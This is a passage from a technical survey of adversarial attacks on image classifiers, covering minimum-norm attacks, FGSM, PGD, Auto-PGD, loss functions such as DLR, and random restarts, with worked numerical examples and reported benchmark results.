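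C is hard to choose. In the ellipse example, with f as the margin and C = 0.1, the minimum of the combined function is at about (1.82, 0.71), where the score is still 1.35, so the attack fails. For any C above about 0.201, the minimum is the true nearest point. A very large C does not move that minimum, but it makes the penalty so steep that gradient steps overshoot the boundary and later steps have to return to it. In practice, too large a C therefore tends to give an unnecessarily large perturbation.

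The best value of C also differs from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a factor of 65,536. C&W therefore runs a binary search over C for each image, commonly trying nine values with up to 10,000 optimisation steps per value.

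Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, keep the penalty but remove the outer search. Their attack adjusts the relative weight of the misclassification term at every step, raising it while the classifier is still correct and lowering it once the classifier is wrong. A single run of 500 steps therefore replaces the whole search. They describe this as a game between one player who chooses the perturbation and another who sets the weight, which is the usual interpretation of the Lagrangian form of a constrained optimisation problem.

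The perturbation itself follows the rule

δ ← prox(δ − t ∇L(x + δ)),

where t is the step size and L = log(1 + e^margin) is a smooth stand-in for a correct answer. The proximal operator, prox, replaces a vector with one that has a smaller norm but stays close to it. It spares the attacker from differentiating the norm, which is awkward in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and useless in ℓ0, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the vector is (0.3, −0.05, 0.02) and the threshold is 0.1. For ℓ1, the operator moves every value towards zero by 0.1 and stops at zero, which gives (0.2, 0, 0). For ℓ0, it deletes values smaller than 0.1 and leaves the rest alone, which gives (0.3, 0, 0). For ℓ∞, it trims the largest values to a common level.

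### Setting the length separately from the direction

Rony and colleagues dispense with the penalty altogether. Their attack, DDN (for "decoupled direction and norm"), uses the gradient only to choose a direction. A simple yes-or-no rule sets the length ε:

- **Direction:** add to δ a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
- **Length:** multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is already misclassified, and by 1.05 if it is not.
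- **New image:** rescale δ to length ε, add it to x, and clip the result to the allowed range.

The image soon begins to cross back and forth over the boundary. Each pair of crossings multiplies the perturbation's length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it keeps shrinking slowly while its direction improves.

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the successful perturbations.

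| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 9 × 10,000 steps | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| DeepFool | 1.969 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 1,000 |

With 100 steps, DDN attacked all the ImageNet images in under ten minutes, while C&W took more than 35 hours. DeepFool succeeded on only 75.4% of the MNIST digits, so its mean perturbation norm on MNIST leaves out the hardest quarter.

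DeepFool does better on ImageNet than it appears to in this table. Its median perturbation length was 0.27, against 0.32 for DDN with 1,000 steps, so it must have found the smaller perturbation on some images. One likely reason is that Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 brightness levels. If an ℓ2 length of 0.32 were spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299×299 colour image, each value would change by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would erase the change. The rounded perturbation is larger, but an attacker could save the resulting image as an ordinary file.

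DDN works only in ℓ2. Rescaling δ to an exact length at every step is a poor fit for sparse norms because it restricts the search. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its attack, FMN, treats ε as an upper bound on the norm of δ. Each iteration takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects δ back within the bound, and clips the pixels.

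FMN also sets its own starting budget. Until it finds a misclassified point, it estimates the distance still to go with the linear formula:

ε = ‖δ‖_p + margin / ‖∇margin‖_q.

In the ellipse example, the first budget is 4/√80 ≈ 0.447, and with a step size of 1 the first move lands on (1.8, 0.6), just as DeepFool's does. The next budget is 0.447 + 0.68/6 ≈ 0.561, and the second move lands on about (1.689, 0.534), where the score is −0.008. Two gradient computations therefore produce a successful perturbation of length 0.561, shorter than DeepFool's 0.566. From then on, FMN changes the budget by a small percentage at each step, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. This percentage shrinks over time, so the budget oscillates less.

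Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attack. With 1,000 queries and the best settings for each image, FMN's advantage was clearest in ℓ1. On one CIFAR-10 network, FMN's median perturbation was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB and 3.75 for the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and follows the boundary towards the original. The attacks' results were much closer in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on one MNIST network (0.79 against 0.94).

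When Pintor and colleagues used one group of settings for a whole dataset, some attacks did far worse. On another MNIST network, FAB's median ℓ1 perturbation rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose only from 2.95 to 4.18. An evaluator using FAB with those settings would have overestimated the network's robustness more than 70-fold.

FMN's performance still depends on its settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) automates the choice of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, but does not tune the budget rule, because that rule adjusts only one number. In a later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), the attack starts with no budget limit so that it can search freely until it finds a first adversarial example.

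A minimum-norm attack can also compete with a fixed-budget attack when both are compared by success rate at a fixed budget. Pintor and colleagues ran FMN and PGD on ImageNet networks with 1,000 queries each. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images for a ResNet-18, and PGD on 61.7%. FMN matched or beat PGD in all six comparisons, although they tested only one budget per norm.

### Changing as few values as possible

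The ℓ0 problem is the hardest to approach with gradients, because the number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace this count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of substantial changes. The attack divides the sum by the number of input values and adds a loss that falls to zero once the network misclassifies the input. When the loss is zero, only the sum affects the perturbation. The attack therefore alternates between causing an error and making the change sparser, and it doesn't need to search for a constant.

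When Cinà and colleagues removed every part of the attack except the smooth count, the attack changed every input value slightly. σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each gradient step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the image is misclassified, and falls slightly whenever it is not.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values. The Brendel–Bethge attack changed 16 when started from a misclassified image, FMN 26 and PDPGD 63. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero changed 5 values in 1.2 seconds per image, while the Brendel–Bethge attack changed 7 in 232 seconds. Cinà and colleagues ran the rival attacks with default settings, whereas Matyasko and Chau had tuned PDPGD's learning rate for their own tests, so PDPGD may need fewer than 63 changes when tuned.

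### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Every attack in this section gives only an upper bound on d(x), the size of the smallest successful perturbation, because a smaller perturbation than the one it finds may exist in a direction it did not search.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how this happens. The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the score be

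f(x) = 4 − max(0, x) − 4·max(0, −x),

and start at x = 1, where the score is 3. The score falls as x increases, so DeepFool moves right and reaches the boundary at x = 4, a distance of 3. The linear approximation is exact along the whole path. But there is another boundary at x = −1, only 2 away, and the gradient at x = 1 gives no sign of it, because the score rises at first in that direction. The other gradient attacks would also set off to the right.

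Different attacks can give very different estimates of the same network's robustness. Rony and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, its robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under C&W and 69.9% under DDN. It fell to 67.3% when they used the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each digit, so even DDN had missed some vulnerable digits. In Croce and Hein's ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool gave a robust accuracy up to 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did for the same network and budget.

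Measuring how far the best upper bound is from the true minimum requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size works. For the two-unit network, the proof has two cases. When x is positive, the score is 4 − x, which reaches zero only at 4. When x is negative, the score is 4 + 4x, which reaches zero only at −1. The score is zero nowhere else, so the smallest perturbation has size exactly 2.

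The same reasoning applies to any ReLU network. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and finding the smallest perturbation within that case is a routine optimisation problem. The trouble is the number of cases, since 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on-off patterns. Exact solvers avoid listing them all by giving each unit a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input a always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities force its output h to equal max(0, a):

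h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

The constraints give h = a when z = 1 and h = 0 when z = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, for which general-purpose solvers exist.

A solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so the size of its smallest perturbation is a lower bound on d(x). The solver then fixes one unit on or off, solves both versions, and keeps splitting, which raises the lower bound. The size of the smallest perturbation found so far is an upper bound on d(x), and the solver can discard any branch whose lower bound exceeds it. When the two bounds meet, their common value is d(x). If the solver runs out of time first, d(x) still lies between them.

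Croce and Hein point out that the exact problem is NP-hard and that exact solvers do not scale to the large networks in common use. NP-hardness means that no known method solves the problem quickly in the worst case. Some lower bounds, such as Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient-based bound, take less computation but can fall well below d(x). Running more attacks on a large network can lower the upper bound, but it does not show how far that bound still is from d(x).

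## Gradient-sign steps and projected gradient descent

The linear approximation behind DeepFool can also be used in fixed-budget attacks, where the aim is to find the change of size at most ε that raises the loss most. If g is the gradient of the loss at the input x, a small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ. There is a formula for the δ within the budget that maximises g·δ, but no general formula for the one that maximises the true loss.

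### One step of full size

By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε can make g·δ larger than ε‖g‖_q. In ℓ∞, the attacker reaches this limit by moving every input value by ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It needs only one gradient computation. The table gives the corresponding steps for the other norms, with g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1 as an example.

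| Norm | Best step for the linearised loss | Example | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1) | ε‖g‖₁ = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | (0.06, −0.08) | ε‖g‖₂ = 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the value with the largest gradient, in the direction of its sign | (0, −0.1) | ε‖g‖∞ = 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ step increases the loss most only because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows every change that an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget of 0.1 allows, and more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the chosen wrong class as the label and steps in the opposite direction to lower that loss.

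The step may push some pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, clipping them back still maximizes the linear loss, because each pixel has its own interval of allowed values and clipping puts it at the end where the loss is highest. Under an ℓ2 constraint, clipping leaves the perturbation's norm below the limit, and the attacker could have used the remainder to change other pixels more.

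Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on three undefended classifiers. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. Preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with 0.1 on the usual scale. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a single gradient was enough to defeat an undefended network, but they don't measure how FGSM performs against a network trained to resist it.

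### Where the linear approximation breaks down

For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact maximum of the loss within the perturbation limit. The margin is linear in the input, so the FGSM step lowers it as much as the limit allows, and the loss always rises as the margin falls.

Curvature can spoil the step. Take again the score f(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4, with the starting point (2, 1) outside the ellipse and an attacker who wants a negative score. The gradient is (4, 8), so the sign step lowers both values by the same amount t, and the score becomes

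4 − 12t + 5t².

The linear approximation contains only the first two terms. The score is negative for t between 0.4 and 2. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM lands on (1.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.75, so the attack succeeds. With a budget of 2.1, it lands on (−0.1, −1.1), where the score is 0.85. The point has passed through the ellipse and out the other side, so the attack fails, even though a change of 0.5 was within the budget and would have succeeded.

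Real networks behave similarly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy at a budget of two brightness levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels barely reduced it further. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reports an error rate of 63–69% over that range. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128 levels, by which point people could no longer recognise the images.

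Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that, for small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to land near the points that a longer search found. At larger budgets, the gradient at x was less useful for finding such points. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found even had a negative inner product with this gradient, so the linear approximation at x predicted that these perturbations would lower the loss.

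FGSM is a fast approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the C&W attack, stresses that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed, not to find the smallest or most damaging change.

### Many small steps

One remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method and used steps of one brightness level. For a budget of ε levels, they set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. The attack is now known by that name, although it increases the loss instead of decreasing it. Their version starts from a random point within the budget. The software library documented in *Adversarial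 Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as ℓ∞ PGD without the random start. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

One iteration has five operations:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point x + δ.
2. Replace g with sign(g) for an ℓ∞ attack, or with g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack.
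3. Multiply the result by the step size α and add it to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation of size at most ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the range of valid pixel values.

The second operation discards the size of the gradient, which can vary by many orders of magnitude between inputs. The step size α is then a distance in pixel units, which makes it easier to choose.

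Projection is simple in both norms. In ℓ∞ each value is treated separately:

δᵢ → max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ)).

In ℓ2 the whole perturbation shrinks by a common factor if it is too long:

δ → δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.12, −0.05). The ℓ∞ projection trims only the first value and gives (0.10, −0.05). The ℓ2 length is 0.13, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies both values by 0.1/0.13 and gives about (0.092, −0.038). (In ℓ1, the projection moves every value towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the absolute values add up to ε.)

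For an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can project and clip in one step, as Kurakin and colleagues did, by limiting each pixel to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). For an ℓ2 attack, clipping after projection only moves pixels closer to their original values, so the result stays within the budget, but it may not be the allowed point nearest to the image before projection.

Here is an ℓ∞ attack on two pixels with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, starting from the original input.

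| Step | Signs of the gradient | δ before projection | δ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) |
| 2 | (+, −) | (0.08, −0.08) | (0.08, −0.08) |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.12, −0.04) | (0.10, −0.04) |

FGSM would have used only the first gradient and finished at (0.10, −0.10). After two steps of PGD, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack moves that pixel back. If the first pixel had started at 0.97, clipping would have limited its change to 0.03.

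The extra steps matter most against networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues tested two such networks, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

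Evaluating the CIFAR-10 network with only FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. But on an MNIST network with ordinary training, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Step size, number of steps and the point to keep

K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα, so an attack with small steps may never reach the edge of its budget. Mądry and colleagues chose steps that add up to more than the budget. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01, which total 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of two brightness levels, which total 14 for a budget of 8.

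On tabular data from cybersecurity, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01. PGD grew stronger with each increase in step size and was stronger than FGSM from 0.05 upwards. The paper describes this as specific to normalised tabular data, but steps that are too short will weaken PGD on any data. It recommends a step of ε divided by the number of steps. In practice that is the minimum, because the perturbation then reaches the edge of the ε-ball only if the gradient never changes sign.

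Steps that are too long can repeatedly overshoot the maximum loss. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks at δ = 0.05. With steps of 0.04, an attack starting at δ = 0 moves to 0.04, then alternates between 0.08 and 0.04 without reaching the peak. A step proportional to the gradient would shrink near the peak, where the slope flattens, but a sign step stays the same length. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, and suggests scaling each step by the gradients accumulated so far.

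Most attackers reduce the step size as the attack goes on. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe several schedules from earlier work. One cuts the step tenfold at two points, and another lowers it from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve.

The usual choice is a fixed sign step of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found this combination suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They prefer to start with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel, and a step size of 0.1 that drops tenfold halfway through and again three quarters of the way through. They warn that even these settings need tuning for each model.

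More iterations do not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest step sizes, and those did not give better final results. PGD with 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily a strong attack.

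The loss can fall from one step to the next, so the last point of a run may be worse than an earlier one. The pseudocode by Gowal and colleagues keeps the best point found so far and allows the attack to stop as soon as the network misclassifies the input. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that returns the perturbation with the highest loss. That point may be classified correctly even when another point in the run is misclassified, so checking the prediction at every step is safer for measuring robust accuracy.

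### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack begins with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the allowed region, and reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are long so that the attack can explore before it settles on one area.

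At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

At least 15 of the 19 steps between iterations 22 and 41 must raise the loss to satisfy the first test. The second test detects cycles. If an attack raises the loss for three steps and returns to its starting point on the fourth, 75% of its steps have raised the loss, but it has made no progress.

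After halving the step size, Auto-PGD restarts from the best point found so far. In the one-pixel example with a peak at 0.05, the best point is 0.04. Two halvings reduce the step size from 0.04 to 0.01, so the next step from the best point lands on the peak. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement, then projects the result into the allowed set.

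Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three fixed step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, on 37 with the margin loss, and on 35 with their own DLR loss. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the most reliable fixed setting, momentum with a step of ε/4, depending on the loss. Its main advantage is that users don't have to choose a step size, since the best fixed value varied a lot from one network to another.

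The exceptions were mostly networks on which a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks' defences had made the gradients unreliable, so that large jumps around the allowed region, a kind of informed random search, worked better than following the gradient in small steps.

Researchers still use Auto-PGD. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) applies it to classifiers of Wi-Fi signals, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new kind of defence.

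### Choosing the loss

The choice of loss often matters more than the step size. Write zᵢ for the score of class i, pᵢ for its probability, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The first term lowers the correct class's score and the rest raise the scores of its rivals. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and the whole gradient is tiny.

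In exact arithmetic, this would not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, but computers round numbers. The cat picture from the beginning has scores of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes no answers. The table shows the resulting probabilities as a computer stores them in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format.

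| Scores multiplied by | Margin | 1 − p(cat) | p(dog) | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.176 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.176 |
| 200 | 180 | 0 | 0 | −0.176 |

At a factor of 20, p(cat) rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient loses the term that lowers the "cat" score but keeps the one that raises the "dog" score. The sign step is still full size but may point in the wrong direction. At a factor of 200, p(dog) rounds to zero, so the "dog" term disappears too. The gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD does not move.

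Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack helps, but the attacker has to choose the constant. If it is too large, all the classes become almost equally probable, and the gradient points towards an average of every wrong class instead of the closest one. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that multiplying one network's scores by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 clearly changed its measured accuracy under PGD. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derives a scaling factor intended to minimise the rounding errors, and reports that attacks using it are stronger than those using the cross-entropy, margin or DLR loss.

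The margin loss avoids probabilities altogether. It is simply minus the margin:

−z_y + (highest score of any wrong class).

For the cat picture, the gradient of the loss is ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat. Multiplying the scores by 200 multiplies this gradient by 200 but does not change its sign. The loss is also positive exactly when the answer is wrong, whereas no fixed cross-entropy threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. But the loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too.

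Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another gap between scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the cat picture this is −0.9/5.1 ≈ −0.176. Any constant that multiplies all the scores or is added to all of them cancels. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the answer is correct and positive when it is wrong.

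Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with different losses on CIFAR-10 networks from many research groups. The table shows results for four of these networks, each named after the group that trained it, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Under cross-entropy | Under DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | 89.98% | 64.42% | 48.96% |
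| Atzmon's group, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% |
| Pang's group, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% |

The last network looks almost perfectly robust when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, but it has virtually no robustness. Croce and Hein checked the cause for the Atzmon network and found that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

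Across all 43 networks, mean robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was at most 5% better than DLR and up to 21% worse.

These results qualify a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients of the loss would not find much better maxima than PGD, which they called a "universal" first-order adversary. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, where changing the loss made little difference, but it cannot hold for PGD on cross-entropy when the computed gradients are zero.

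No loss is best on every network, and cross-entropy beats DLR on Mądry's network. Antoniou and colleagues therefore switch between losses during a single run. On 25 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, switching beat every single-loss version of PGD. They explain that the switches move the attack to more distant points, so it explores more of the allowed region.

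### Trying several wrong classes

The margin and DLR losses target whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, but another wrong class may be easier to reach within the budget. Consider a linear classifier with three classes and one input value, which the attack can change by δ, with |δ| ≤ 1. The first wrong class trails the correct one by 0.5 − 0.4δ and the second by 0.6 + 0.8δ. At δ = 0 the first is closer, so an attack using the margin loss increases δ. It stops at δ = 1, where the first class still trails by 0.1, although at δ = −1 the second class would lead the correct one by 0.2.

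Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by running PGD once for each wrong class t, with the loss z_t − z_y. Their attack, called MultiTargeted, is untargeted despite its name. For a linear classifier, each of these losses is linear, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point when the set of allowed inputs is convex. Gowal and colleagues prove that the best result over all the wrong classes is then the true optimum.

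Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. With two runs, PGD on the margin loss succeeded on 96.16% of attackable inputs, and on 92.39% of those where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. MultiTargeted always succeeded. For deep networks the proof no longer applies, and they constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted.

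Croce and Hein's targeted version of DLR uses z_y − z_t as the numerator and changes the denominator to the highest score minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest. The change is necessary because the original denominator equals the new numerator when y has the highest score and t the third-highest. The loss would then be −1 at every nearby point, so its gradient would be zero.

A separate run for every wrong class would take too much computation on ImageNet, so Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. In 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR with five restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 48.96% to 37.29% for the Zhang and Wang network, but only from 46.03% to 44.28% for the Mądry network.

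The advantage disappears on MNIST. Untargeted DLR was the stronger attack on six of nine networks. When Gowal and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST network, carefully tuned ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.36%.

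## Randomness inside the attack

PGD started from the original input takes the same path every time, so running it again gives the same result. If the attacker first adds random noise within the budget, each run starts from a different point and may end at a different one.

The two-unit network used earlier shows how a random start can help. Its score is f(x) = 4 − max(0, x) − 4·max(0, −x), the input is x = 1, and the boundaries are at 4 and −1. With a budget of 2.5, the attack can reach any point between −1.5 and 3.5. PGD started from x = 1 always fails, because it moves right and stops at 3.5, where the score is still 0.5. A run from a point drawn uniformly from the allowed range succeeds with probability 0.3, because 30% of the range lies to the left of zero, where the score falls towards the left and PGD ends at −1.5 with a score of −2.

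A minimum-norm attack has no fixed perturbation budget within which to sample random starting points. Croce and Hein start FAB's extra runs at a random point whose distance from the original input is half the size of the smallest perturbation found so far, so the starting points move closer to the input as the attack finds smaller perturbations.

### A random step before the gradient step

Random noise can also help an attack that computes only one gradient. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an Inception v3 network that had been trained on images attacked with a single gradient step. Training had made the loss curve sharply in a small region around each image, so the gradient at the image itself pointed in a poor direction for an attack. This made the network appear more resistant to single-step attacks than it was.

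This is gradient masking, but the gradients were not flat like those of the PDF detector. The average gradient was larger than in an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but a single step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the gap between the losses under FGSM and PGD was small early in training and large at the end.

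The attack that Tramèr's group proposed, R+FGSM, moves away from the image before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(noise),

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′)).

The noise is an independent normal draw for each pixel, so each pixel moves up or down by α with equal probability. The two steps together change no pixel by more than ε.

Suppose an attack can change one pixel by at most 0.1, and the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, except within 0.01 of the original value, where it falls. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 0.1 and lowers the loss. R+FGSM with α = 0.05 first takes a random step of 0.05, which moves the pixel out of that region, then uses the slope there and brightens the pixel by 0.05. The total change is 0.1 if the random step brightened the pixel and zero if it darkened it.

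When α = ε/2, about half the pixels receive the full change and the rest receive none. If the loss is linear with gradient g, FGSM raises it by ε‖g‖₁. The random step adds nothing on average, so R+FGSM raises it by only (ε − α)‖g‖₁, which is half as much when α = ε/2. The random step helps only if it makes the gradient useful enough to make up for this smaller increase.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. They used a variant that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the error rates.

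| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single-step attacks | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The second network misclassifies 22.0% of images without any attack, so a single gradient step achieved very little against it. Adding a random step first raised the error rate by 38 percentage points. The last two columns compare attacks with two half-size steps, in which the first step is either random or follows the gradient. Following the gradient first worked better on the other three networks, but on the second network the gradient at the image was a worse direction than a random one.

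The gain on the ordinary networks is harder to reconcile with the linear calculation, which predicts that a random step weakens the attack when the gradient at the image is reliable. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data. In their MNIST tests, R+FGSM changed the error rate on five ordinary networks by between −1.6 and +5.0 points relative to FGSM. On four of the five networks trained on FGSM images, it added between 12.6 and 36.3 points. The fifth was trained with random input dropout, which had already limited the masking. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a random start weakened one-step attacks in its tests, as the linear calculation predicts.

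### Where many random starts end up

An attacker can also repeat an iterative attack from many random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees.

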